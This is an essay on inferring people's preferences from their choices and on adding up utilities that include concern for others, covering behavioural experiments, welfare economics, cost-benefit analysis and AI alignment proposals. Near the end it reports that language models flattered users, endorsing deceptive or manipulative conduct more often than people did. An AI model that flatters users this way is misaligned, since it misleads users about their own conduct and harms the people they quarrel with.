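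Hutcherson and colleagues had participants repeatedly choose between $50 each and some other division of money between themselves and a stranger. In the model fitted to these choices, a person weighs both payoffs and gathers noisy evidence about which option is better until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. People with a low threshold decide faster and make more mistakes. Most people put more weight on their own payoff than on a stranger's, so they usually prefer the selfish option when the two payoffs conflict. Their mistakes are therefore more often generous than selfish.

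The Boltzmann rule gives a similar result. If Ann's λ is 0.3, she values keeping her benefit at 6 and passing it on at 3. With a β of 0.5, she passes it on 18 per cent of the time, and each time is a mistake by her own standards. If she is tired and her β falls to 0.25, she passes it on 32 per cent of the time. An observer who thought β was still 0.5 would conclude that her λ had risen to 0.45. If her λ were 0.9, tiredness would lower the rate from 82 per cent to 68, and she would seem to care less.

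Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, tested whether making a choice harder changes how generous people look. Each of 300 students made 240 choices between taking one sum of money for themselves and giving another sum to someone else. Half saw each sum as a single number, while the others had to add two parts to get it, such as €3.52 + €1.14.

The students who had to do the sums responded less to changes in the amounts. They also took the money for themselves slightly less often, in 42.9 per cent of choices compared with 45.2 per cent for students who saw plain amounts. On average, students who saw plain amounts were indifferent when their own payment was 47 per cent of the other person's (λ = 0.47), while those who did the sums were indifferent at 53 per cent (λ = 0.53). The arithmetic raised λ, but it is implausible that it made the students kinder.

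Witzig's explanation is that people who perceive amounts unclearly fall back on a default idea of how they compare. If r is the true ratio of one's own payment to the other person's and m is the default ratio, the perceived ratio is on average

r^α × m^(1−α),

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as perception gets noisier. Suppose Ann's λ is 0.57. She should keep her 6, since the ratio of 6 to 10 is above 0.57. But if m is 0.4 and α is 0.8, the ratio seems to her to be about 0.55, and she passes the benefit on. With a default ratio of 1, noise would have the opposite effect and make her look more selfish.

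To check this, Witzig had the same students judge whether one number was larger than half of another, using the same numbers as before. The students earned money for speed and accuracy, and nobody else gained from their answers. Those who had to do the sums again chose the first number less often, as they had when it was a payment to themselves. This suggests that they had misjudged the amounts rather than become more generous. The choices about giving could not have settled this alone, because they were compatible with default ratios from about 0.5 to 1.7.

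### Why shopping hides concern for others

Pressure, confusion and noise can make people look more caring than they are, and markets can hide people's concern for others. In *Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?*, Heidhues and Riedel say that a person behaves as if selfish when her purchases, at given prices and income, do not depend on what anyone else has.

Suppose Ann is buying tea and coffee for herself. Let m(tea, coffee) be her own value from drinking them, and let her overall utility be V(m, what others have), which rises with m. She is one of many shoppers, so her purchases don't change the prices that Ben pays. She gets the most out of her money by comparing what another unit of each drink would add to V:

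tea: (effect of m on V) × (effect of tea on m)
coffee: (effect of m on V) × (effect of coffee on m).

Her concern for Ben affects only the first factor, which is the same in both lines and so cancels when she compares them. She therefore buys the same basket whether her λ is 0.8, 0 or −0.5. The same is true if she is averse to inequality in the way Fehr and Schmidt describe, as long as she still wants more for herself.

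Heidhues and Riedel also prove the converse, that a person's utility must have this separable form if her demand is smooth, she always has some use for more money, and her purchases never depend on what others have. Economists can thus use purchases to test whether preferences are separable, but not to learn how someone with separable preferences feels about other people. When everyone's preferences are separable, the market reaches the same prices and allocations as a market of egoists with the same tastes.

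Such a market can still be inefficient when people care about each other, as Ray and Vohra noted. In one of Heidhues and Riedel's examples, two altruists each give the other's own value a weight of 0.9, and one of them owns everything. The owner's utility is 1.59 and the other's is 1.43. If the owner gave away a twentieth, these would rise to 1.73 and 1.60. The market doesn't produce this transfer because the other person has nothing to trade. Allowing gifts would solve the problem here, but in larger groups each rich altruist may wait for another to give.

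Concern for others does show up in purchases in several situations. If Ann wants a bigger car than her neighbour's, her preferences are no longer separable, because how much she values size depends on what he drives. If she is rich and dislikes inequality strongly enough, she may leave some of her money unspent. She will also contribute more to a park if she cares about its other users, since her contribution, unlike her tea, affects them directly.

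Choices under risk can also reveal some kinds of concern. Suppose Ann is envious, and her neighbour Ben will be rich if house prices rise and poor if they fall. She would hate to be poor while he was rich, so she has a reason to invest in houses that a selfish person would not have. A linear altruist has no such reason, because an extra unit is worth the same to her whatever Ben has. λ therefore doesn't affect her investments, just as it doesn't affect her shopping.

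Apart from gifts and donations, most of the entries in a person's bank statements would be the same whether she loved her neighbours or hated them, so we can't infer from the statements that she cares only about herself.

### Inferring values from other values

People have views about many things they never get to act on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom, which few people have ever had to show. An AI system that learned only from behaviour would have to predict such attitudes from a limited sample, and the more things it could affect, the more attitudes it would need to predict correctly. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem.

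One could predict what someone wants by assuming they want what similar people want, as music services do when they recommend songs. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this would work for attitudes that depend on someone's particular circumstances, or for events that have never happened before. But people do predict each other's attitudes in such cases. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health, which he presumably values.

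The proposal is to have machines reason in the same way. Many things matter to people because of what they lead to, so if we know that someone values an end and believes that something would bring it about, we can infer that they value the means. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes.

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. In the simplest version, the impact of o on another outcome x is

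[V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)],

where P is the probability that the person gives to x. The first bracket is how much x matters to her, and the second is how much difference she thinks o makes to it.

Suppose an observer has learned from Ann's past choices that Ben being healthy instead of ill is worth 10 to her. Ben's town may get a new water supply, which Ann can't bring about or prevent. If she believes it would raise his chance of staying healthy from 70 to 90 per cent, it is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 to her. The observer can then infer how much she values the water supply for Ben's sake, even though she has never had a chance to show this through a choice.

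This also partly explains why she cares, which, as de Font-Reaulx notes, an ordinary utility function omits. Ann may value Ben's health for his sake, or because he drives her to work. If she buys a car, her concern for his health should shrink only in the second case. An observer who had recorded only the 10 could not have predicted whether it would.

To apply the proposal, the observer has to know what Ann believes, because if she thinks the water is already safe, the new supply is worth nothing to her. The observer also has to know r(o), which cannot be inferred from her other values. For example, she may care about the river that the water would come from, and nothing she wants for Ben would reveal that. Her values also have to fit together as the formula requires. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that people compute expected values, but people who do this could still value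 means and ends inconsistently. List's dictators seem to have valued the same gift differently depending on their other options.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless. The same question arises when people care about others. If Ann wants to send Ben a useless medicine because she thinks it will cure him, a helper has to choose between helping her send it and helping her make him well.

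### Goals or irrationality?

All of these inferences assume some connection between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why such an assumption is needed. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

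For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose we know exactly what Ann would do in every possible situation, including that she would pass the benefit worth 10 to Ben. The following pairs of planner and reward function all fit her behaviour.

| How Ann chooses | What Ann wants |
|---|---|
| She picks the best option | Benefits for herself and, with a weight of 0.8, for Ben |
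| She picks the worst option | The reverse, with both of them as badly off as possible |
| She picks whatever is most rewarding at once | To do exactly what she does in each situation |
| She acts from habit, whatever she wants | Nothing |

Watching Ann for longer cannot rule any of them out, because they all predict the same behavior from her in every situation. Watching her with other partners helped to separate λ from the cost of helping, but it does not help here because that method assumes a planner, the Boltzmann rule.

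Scientists usually choose the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them, and show that preferring simplicity does not help to choose between such pairs.

1. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce Ann's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
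2. The last two rows of the table add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. A program for the habit, for instance, needs only the list of what she does. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. The second row is the first with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. The two cancel, and the program is hardly any longer. An Ann who wants to harm Ben and always fails is about as simple as one who wants to help him and succeeds.

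They also argue that a description people would accept as reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. This part is a conjecture, not a proof. The rest depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language to give any chosen pair a very short description.

They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about each other's motives. Asking Ann would still require such assumptions, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

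Few people would take seriously the possibility that Ann wants to hurt Ben and keeps failing, so an assumption that rules it out is easy to accept. It is harder to decide what Ann wanted when she gave $5 at the door. DellaVigna and colleagues treated the discomfort of refusing as a real loss of welfare for donors, and so concluded that the visit made them worse off on average. Someone else could call the discomfort a bias and exclude it from what she wants, or think that she cares about the hospital but needs a fundraiser to prompt her to give. Her $5 gift is consistent with all three views, but they have different implications for whether a helper should warn her about the next visit.

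## Adding up utilities that already include other people

An assistant that serves only Ann can take her overall utility as its goal, including her concern for Ben. But one that serves a whole town has to weigh one resident's gain against another's, and the obvious way is to add up everyone's utility. If those utilities already include concern for other people, some residents will count for more than others.

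### How the popular come to count twice

Suppose Ben and Carl each put a weight of 0.5 on Ann's own value, and nobody else cares about anyone. The assistant can produce a benefit worth 6 to Ann or one worth 10 to Ben.

| | 6 to Ann | 10 to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| V(Ann) | 6 | 0 |
| V(Ben) | 3 | 10 |
| V(Carl) | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of overall utilities | 12 | 10 |
| Sum of own values | 6 | 10 |

Ann's benefit of 6 counts fully in her own utility and at half weight in each of the other two. The sum of overall utilities is therefore 2·v(Ann) + v(Ben) + v(Carl), so her benefit adds more to the sum than Ben's, although his is larger.

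If all three cared about each other with a weight of 0.5, each person's own value would have a weight of 2. The totals would be 12 and 20, and the larger benefit would rank higher, as it does when we add up own values. With n people who all put the same weight λ on each other, the sum of overall utilities is 1 + (n − 1)λ times the sum of own values. If this factor is positive, the two sums rank outcomes the same way.

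The ranking changes only if some people receive more concern in total than others. Suppose Ann cares only about Ben, Ben only about Carl and Carl only about Ann, each with a weight of 0.5. Each person favors one of the others, but everyone's own value counts 1.5 times in the sum, so the ranking stays the same. This also holds when people care about each other's overall utility, provided the system is coherent. If the weights each person receives add up to the same number c, everyone's own value counts 1/(1 − c) times.

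In real towns, people receive very different amounts of concern. A child with a large family gets a lot, while a newcomer who lives alone gets little. Hatred makes the problem worse. If Ben and Carl each put a weight of −0.5 on Ann's own value, her value has zero weight in the total, and the assistant has no reason to do anything for her. If a third person hated her as much, the assistant would give things up to make her worse off.

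If people can pass value to one another like money, all three can do better than they do when Ann gets 6. Ben can take the 10 and pass 6.5 of it to Ann. His overall utility is then 3.5 + 3.25 = 6.75 instead of 3, and Carl's is 3.25 instead of 3. So when such transfers are possible, even people who care about Ann should want the assistant to produce the larger benefit first, and the figure of 12 can't be defended as a way of respecting what Ben and Carl want.

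### The case for leaving external preferences out

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he argued that people's right to equal consideration requires us to respect their personal preferences but ignore their external ones, to avoid double counting.

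Dworkin's example is a town that can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Some residents never swim but admire athletes and want the swimmers to have their pool. Suppose there are 40 swimmers, 20 admirers and 50 theatregoers. If everyone votes, the pool wins by 60 to 50, as if half of the swimmers had voted twice. The theatregoers outnumber the swimmers and lose only because fewer people admire them.

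The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, reached part of this conclusion from a different starting point. In a 1977 essay, he argued that we should leave sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the total. He thought we should count other people's preferences out of general goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This protects Ann from people who hate her, but the newcomer whom nobody loves still counts for less than people whose friends add to their weight. In 1988, Harsanyi excluded kindly external preferences too.

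If the assistant leaves Ben's love for Ann out of the total, Ben can still act on it by giving her his own money or, as above, most of his own benefit. But he can't give her other people's share.

External and personal preferences are hard to separate when one causes the other. Dworkin discussed white students who want white classmates. Each student's preference is about his own education, but it comes from what he thinks of black people. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) lists personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem for anyone who wants to "launder" preferences before adding them up. Dworkin doubted that a political system could filter out such preferences one by one, so he proposed legal rights that remove a decision from the vote when external preferences are likely to determine the result.

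### Is a parent's concern part of the parent's own good?

The assistant has to know people's own values to add them up, and the conditions for inferring them from behaviour are demanding. But even if it knew them exactly, it might be wrong to add up only those. If Ben's daughter Ann falls ill, Ben will sleep badly and worry all day. It seems strange to say that his life is going as well as before.

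In *The “Relationship Premium”*, Kimball-Stanley (2018) makes this objection to the way governments usually assess regulations. Such assessments measure the direct effects on individuals, and sometimes people's abstract preferences about matters unconnected to them, but they leave out the effects on those individuals' loved ones. Kimball-Stanley argues that these effects may be separate costs and benefits for the loved ones, and are more than opinions about other people's lives.

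*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (Ng 1999) distinguishes the "minding effect", where people are happy because others are happy, from the "concerning effect", where they care about others' welfare beyond any difference it makes to their own happiness. Ng would include the minding effect in the total, because it is somebody's happiness, and exclude the concerning effect, because including it would count the others' happiness twice.

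Suppose that Ben and Carl each put a weight of 0.5 on Ann, and that m of this 0.5 represents happiness they feel themselves when she benefits. Under Ng's rule, Ann's benefit of 6 then scores 6(1 + 2m), which is more than the 10 for Ben's benefit if m is above one third. Ben therefore gets his benefit if m is 0.2, since Ann's scores only 8.4, but Ann gets hers if m is 0.4, since it then scores 10.8.

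An observer cannot infer m from Ben's sacrifices for Ann, because they show how much he would give up for her but not how he feels about the result. The observer could learn more from what Ben would give up if he knew he would never hear how things turned out.

Ng's rule reduces the advantage of being loved but does not remove it. A hospital that followed the rule would save a patient with five devoted children before an equally ill patient who has nobody, because more people would grieve for the first. Some would accept this unequal treatment in order to take grief seriously. Others would reply that both patients have the same claim to treatment, and that treating them as equals matters more than how much happiness the hospital produces. This disagreement is about fairness, so better measurement of own values would not resolve it.

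### Overvold on self-sacrifice

Economists often avoid these questions by defining a person's welfare as getting what she wants, all things considered. The philosopher Mark Overvold showed in 1980 that nobody can sacrifice their own interests under a common version of this definition.

1. To sacrifice herself, a person must knowingly and voluntarily choose something worse for her than an alternative she could have had.
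2. If she chooses voluntarily and knows the facts, she does what she most wants to do, all things considered.
3. According to the definition, what a well-informed person most wants to do is what is best for her.
4. So what she did was best for her, and it was not a sacrifice.

If Ann's λ is 0.8, her V is 6 when she keeps her benefit and 8 when she passes it on. If V is her welfare, passing it on makes her better off by 2. By the same reasoning, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends greatly increases his own welfare.

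Overvold's remedy was to count a desire towards Ann's welfare at a given time only if what she wants could not be the case at that time unless she existed then. Her wish to eat well tonight passes this test, but her wish that Ben should have the 10 fails it, since he could have it in a world without her. For most purposes, welfare measured by the remaining desires is close to own value.

Derek Parfit gave a different reason in 1984 for restricting the list. In his example, you meet a stranger with a serious illness and hope she recovers. Years later she does, but you never hear about it. Your desire has come true, but it is hard to see how this has made your life go better.

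The restriction is probably both too strict and too loose. It excludes the desire for a good name after death, which some people regard as part of their own good. But Ann's concern for Ben could still count if it were reworded as a desire to be alive while Ben is prospering, since that requires her to exist. To exclude it, we would also have to ask why she wants this.

Chris Heathwood argued in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) that no restriction is necessary, because a desire theory can measure welfare by all the desires a person satisfies over her lifetime instead of by what she most wants at the moment of choice. Suppose Ann would satisfy desires worth 8 by passing the benefit on. By keeping it, she would satisfy desires worth 6 that she has now and desires worth 4 that she will have next year, when she will want to travel. She most wants to pass it on, but doing so leaves her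 worse off by 2 over her lifetime, so it is a self-sacrifice.

Heathwood's reply answers the objection that sacrifice is impossible, but it doesn't help the assistant that has to add up the utilities of a town. Ann's desire for Ben's good still raises her welfare when he benefits, so his benefit still counts in both their totals. And if she would not have wanted to travel next year, the theory again implies that she gained by giving up her 6.

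### The larger apartment

Governments face the same problem when they use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a park or a safer road is worth building. They compare its cost with the most that people would pay for it. Bergstrom's example of a couple, Alice and Bob, shows why it matters which measure of willingness to pay a government uses.

*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) gives an example in which Alice and Bob keep separate budgets and can rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. The apartment has a study only Alice would use and a lounge only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits come to $300 if we include what they would pay for each other's rooms and $200 if we don't.

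Suppose Alice and Bob take the apartment and pay $125 each. Each gets a room worth $100 to them, and so loses $25 of own value. Since each cares half as much about the other's loss as about their own, each is worse off by $37.50 overall. The total of $300 was misleading because it included Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but left out her regret that he has to pay for it. If she counts both, her concern for him gives her a further reason to refuse.

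Bergstrom (2006) concludes that we should add up private valuations if people's concern for others respects what those others want for themselves. According to the working paper version of that article, Milgrom also maintained in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) that the sum of private valuations is the right measure. Michael Hanemann disagreed, arguing that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. Several environmental economists also found it hard to accept that altruistic values should be ignored.

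The apartment example suggests an answer to Hanemann. Alice's affection drops out because it applies to Bob's costs as well as his benefits, so nobody has to call it illegitimate. This no longer works if she is paternalistic. Suppose she wants Bob to have a lounge but doesn't mind what he pays, and he feels the same about her study. Each then gains $150 and pays $125, so both want the apartment, although each loses $25 if we count only their own benefits and costs. Michael Jones-Lee found that when people care specifically about others' safety, the right figure lies between the private valuations and the full altruistic ones. Hanemann therefore seems to be right about some kinds of concern, and Bergstrom and Milgrom about the kind that defers to other people's judgement.

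A lot of money can depend on whether the sum includes people's concern for others. W. Kip Viscusi and colleagues asked residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a hazard. On average, residents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone.

Any project that passes Bergstrom's test, meaning that its private benefits exceed its cost, can make everyone better off if the cost is shared suitably. However, some projects that fail the test could also make everyone better off. Suppose Ann values Ben's gains 1.2 times as highly as her own, and a project would cost her 10 and give him 9. He gains 9, and she gains 10.8 − 10 = 0.8. The project is still wasteful, because she could have given him the 10 directly and gained 12 − 10 = 2.

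For such cases, Bergstrom starts from a situation in which no transfer of money would please everyone. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, private valuations then correctly indicate the direction of change. If the private benefits of slightly more parkland add up to less than its cost, no increase in parkland can make some people better off and nobody worse off, however they share the cost.

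### What to ask

A survey has to get people to report the right number. Alice and Bob will each answer $150 if an analyst asks what they would pay for the larger apartment, but $100 if the analyst asks for the most each would pay when they split the cost equally. Bergstrom suggests a simpler question, which asks what each would pay for their own benefits, ignoring the other's.

For many public goods, people can't easily separate the two. One survey asked households what they would pay for a programme to increase the number of whooping cranes by a tenth. Respondents might have thought that the cranes depended on their contribution alone, or that people like them would all have to pay the same tax. Someone who cares about the other taxpayers could name a much larger sum in the first case. In a follow-up to a similar survey about wildlife, about 40 per cent said that they wanted to do their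 fair share. Others mentioned the pleasure of contributing to a good cause, which Andreoni calls warm glow.

In theory, telling each respondent that everyone else will pay exactly what the project is worth to them solves the problem. Nobody else then gains or loses, so an altruist has only her own benefit to value. Johansson and Kriström (2021), in *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments*, show that she will give the same answer as an egoist. However, people asked to name a sum may name a very high or very low one to influence the decision.

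Researchers therefore often ask people to vote yes or no to a fixed charge for everyone, which gives them less reason to exaggerate but means their answers again reflect their concern for others. In Johansson and Kriström's example, two people have 20,000 each to spend, and a project would improve the environment by 1 per cent. It is worth 198 to the altruist herself and 394 to the other person. She would vote for a charge of up to 264, more than her own 198, because he would pay less than the project is worth to him. If the project were worth only about 132 to him, and the rest of the example changed to match, she would vote for a charge of up to only 159, less than her own 198.

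Beeson, Chilton and colleagues, in *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, propose asking people what they would pay for a project if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Behind this "veil of ignorance", a respondent has an equal chance of being anyone, rich or poor, and judges the project by how it shares out benefits and costs. Her answer includes her concern for others, but she can't favour her own position.

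Beeson and colleagues compare this measure with ordinary private and altruistic valuations and find that only their measure consistently identifies projects whose winners could compensate the losers. But their test adds up gains and losses in overall utility. In the opening example, if Ben and Carl care about what Ann gets from a project but not about the tax she pays for it, a project that spends almost 12 to give her something worth 6 would pass. Anyone who thinks this counts her twice will not accept the test. In their equations, private valuations also identify the right projects if everyone puts the same weight on everyone else's benefits and money, for the same reason that equal concern cancelled out above.

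### When other people's opinions make no difference

Sometimes a decision can leave out people's opinions about each other without overriding anyone. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green, 2019) starts from Mill's view that a group may do what all its members want, provided this does not damage the interests of anyone outside the group. An outsider's mere dislike of the plan does not count as damage, so Mill's rule seems to permit more than a rule that requires everybody's agreement.

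Green proves that the two rules permit exactly the same changes if people's preferences meet certain conditions:

- People care only about interests, their own and possibly other people's.
- They are non-paternalistic, which here means that they accept any change that does not harm their own interest and that everyone else accepts.
- How they trade off the interests of some people does not depend on how everyone else is doing.
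- They agree on how much difference each change makes to a person's interest.

There are also some technical conditions, and it must be possible to improve everyone's situation at once, by their interests and by their preferences.

Suppose Ann and Ben want to make a change that leaves Carl's interest as it was. Under these conditions, Carl's overall utility rises with his own interest and never falls when Ann's or Ben's overall utility rises. The change makes Ann and Ben better off, so Carl has no objection. Green's proof also rules out the case where there are several outsiders and each objects because the others do.

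The conditions exclude many of the preferences found in the laboratory experiments. If Carl hates Ben, he does not count as non-paternalistic in Green's sense, because he would object to a plan that harmed nobody. The third condition excludes someone who wants others to gain only while they are poorer than he is, which is roughly how inequality-averse people behave.

Green illustrates the condition about agreement with housing. One person may think that moving from a hovel to a cottage matters more to Ben than moving from a mansion to a palace, while another thinks the opposite. If so, the two cannot be weighing the same interest of Ben's, even though both care about him.

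Mill's rule overrides nobody who meets the conditions, and for anyone else we can at least see which condition they don't meet. But neither rule settles the choice between 6 for Ann and 10 for Ben. Ann wants the first and Ben the second, so one of them loses whichever the assistant picks.

### Assistance games

Computer scientists have proposed building machines whose goal is to satisfy human preferences, which the machines have to learn. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, a person and a machine share one payoff, the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about it from what the person does, and the person can choose actions that teach the machine.

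Suppose the machine can deliver the 6 to Ann or the 10 to Ben, and assigns equal probability to Ann's λ being 0 or 0.8. Delivering the 6 to Ann is worth 6 to her in either case, while delivering the 10 to Ben is worth 0 or 8 to her, or 4 on average. If the machine has to act at once, it gives Ann the 6. If it can ask her first, the result is worth 6 to her half the time and 8 the other half, or 7 on average, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1 to ask. Russell sees this as a source of safety, because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it.

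A machine that serves only Ann cares about Ben exactly as much as she does. If her λ is zero, it will take things from him whenever this helps her and nothing prevents it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell therefore considers machines that take everyone's preferences into account, and asks what they should do about preferences that concern other people. In the formula there, someone's utility depends on her own "intrinsic well-being", w, and on how she feels about other people's:

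V(Ann) = w(Ann) + C·w(Ben) − E·[w(Ben) − w(Ann)] + P·[w(Ann) − w(Ben)].

C is how much she cares about Ben, E is her envy and P is her pride in being ahead of him. A negative C is malice. Collecting the terms gives

V(Ann) = (1 + E + P)·w(Ann) + (C − E − P)·w(Ben).

With C = 0.2, E = 0.2 and P = 0.1, the weights are 1.3 for Ann and −0.1 for Ben. Ann is fond of Ben, but her envy and pride outweigh her fondness, so she would accept a small loss to make him worse off.

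Russell follows Harsanyi in thinking that machines should ignore malice, but he finds envy and pride harder to dismiss, since much of what people strive for is to do well compared with others. The formula shows why a machine would struggle to treat malice differently from envy and pride. An Ann with no envy or pride and a C of about −0.077 makes the same choices as the Ann above, because −0.1/1.3 is about −0.077. The machine could not tell from her choices alone whether to exclude her attitude to Ben from the total as malice or keep it as envy.

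If the machine deleted only the negative weights, it would still count kindness, and Ann's 6 would score 12 as before. To avoid this, it would have to add up only the w's, which are the hardest quantities for it to learn.

### Standards instead of totals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to maximising people's combined preferences at all. They call it part of a "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying those preferences as much as possible, and that alignment means matching the preferences of one person or of many.

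They argue that this fails even for a single person. Methods that learn a reward function from someone's behaviour assume that her preferences are complete, don't change over time or with context, and don't depend on her relations with others. If her preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what it would mean for a system to match them. When there are many people, the preferences that researchers collect may not reflect people's welfare or what it is acceptable to want. Finding the best outcome for everyone would take too much computation, and people could gain by misreporting what they want.

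Concern for others makes misreporting easy. Suppose Ben puts a weight of 0.5 on Ann, as before, but Carl puts only 0.1 on her. Ann's 6 then scores 6 × 1.6 = 9.6 in the sum of overall utilities and loses to Ben's 10. If Carl claims his weight is 0.5, Ann's 6 scores 12 and wins. Carl is slightly better off, and nobody can easily show that he doesn't love her that much.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards for its social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people it affects. There would be many systems with different standards, rather than one powerful system serving the preferences of humanity as a whole. A benefits office and a personal assistant, for example, could treat Ann's feelings for Ben differently. The office's standards might require it to ignore who loves whom and consider only need. The assistant's standards might require it to buy Ben a present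 when Ann asks, but forbid it to cheat the shop.

This makes the choice between v and V depend on what a system is for, which seems more sensible than looking for one answer. But somebody has to negotiate the standards, and a resident with many friends will have more people speaking for her in the negotiations too. The contractualist methods that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour offer some protection if, as in T. M. Scanlon's version, people may object to a principle only because of what it would mean for an individual, not because many others share the objection. Standards also leave hard choices within a role. If Ann and Ben are equally needy, the benefits office still has to compare 6 with 10. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, and do not claim to have a decisive argument.

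### Whom do raters speak for?

Developers of language models already combine many people's judgements when they train on ratings of the models' answers. The raters usually have no use for the answers, so it is unclear whose interests the ratings represent.

OpenAI's instructions to the contractors who rated answers for its 2022 InstructGPT models mixed several standpoints. In borderline cases, the contractors were to choose the answer they would rather get from an assistant trying to help them with the task. They also had to consider whether an answer was true and whether it could harm other people, the environment or institutions. A rating therefore combined a guess about the answer's value to the user, based on the rater's own tastes, with concern for third parties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related complaint that developers confuse judgements about whether an answer meets a particular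 norm with all-things-considered preferences.

The right way to combine ratings depends on the raters' standpoint. Suppose seven of ten raters choose a short answer and three choose a long one. If they were guessing what one user wants, their ratings are ten pieces of evidence about one person, and the three were probably wrong. If they were reporting what they want for themselves, a short answer would serve the three less well, and a developer should ask how much they mind. A method that fits one reward function to all ten ratings doesn't distinguish between these cases.

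Users who rate the answers they receive are more likely to judge them by their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and said that an extra training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, people who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated these answers as better.

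Suppose Ann asks a model for advice after an argument with Ben, who has no chance to rate the answers. A developer who trains on her ratings alone gives Ben only as much weight as she does while she is angry with him, which undercounts him rather than double counting him. Her ratings also aren't a good measure of her own welfare if she would have been happier after apologising.

One remedy is to ask people for both judgements. In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI had about a thousand people from various countries rank answers to contentious questions, once for themselves and once for the world at large. A developer can compare the two rankings to see where people want something for themselves that they would not recommend for everyone. The comparison doesn't separate v from V exactly, since a personal ranking can still include concern for others. A developer who added the two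 rankings together, and also collected ratings from the people likely to be affected, would count the same interests several times.

### One claimant or two?

The total also depends on how many claimants there are. Suppose Ann and Ben are a couple, and the town can either give each of them a benefit worth 6 or give Carl, who lives alone, a benefit worth 10.

| How the town counts the couple | Score for the couple | Score for Carl | Who gets the benefit |
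|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, own values | 12 | 10 | The couple |
| One claimant, sum of their own values | 12 | 10 | The couple |
| One claimant, average of their own values | 6 | 10 | Carl |
| Two people, overall utilities with λ = 1 | 24 | 10 | The couple |

Treating the couple as one agent doesn't change their weight if their joint utility is the sum of what each of them gets. But it halves their weight if the town puts every claimant on the same scale, for example by giving each household one vote or by letting every claimant's utility run from 0 to 1. Counting them separately by their overall utilities increases their weight. The couple would then win even if Carl's benefit were worth 20, because each partner's benefit is also counted in the other's utility, while nobody else's utility includes Carl's.

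Analysts can make either mistake with survey data. The question about whooping cranes asked what the respondent's household would pay. Suppose a couple would pay $30 between them, and the analyst interviews one partner. The couple counts for $30 if the analyst multiplies the answer by the number of households, but for $60 if the analyst multiplies it by the number of adults. If the analyst instead asks both partners what they would each pay themselves, and each includes the other's enjoyment, the total is again too high, as with Alice and Bob.

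Tests of the unitary household model can't show which method is right. A couple in which one partner decides everything would pass them, and a town that counted this couple as one claimant would be counting only that partner. So it seems right to let a couple state jointly what they want, if they wish to, but still count each partner's own values when deciding how much they should get.
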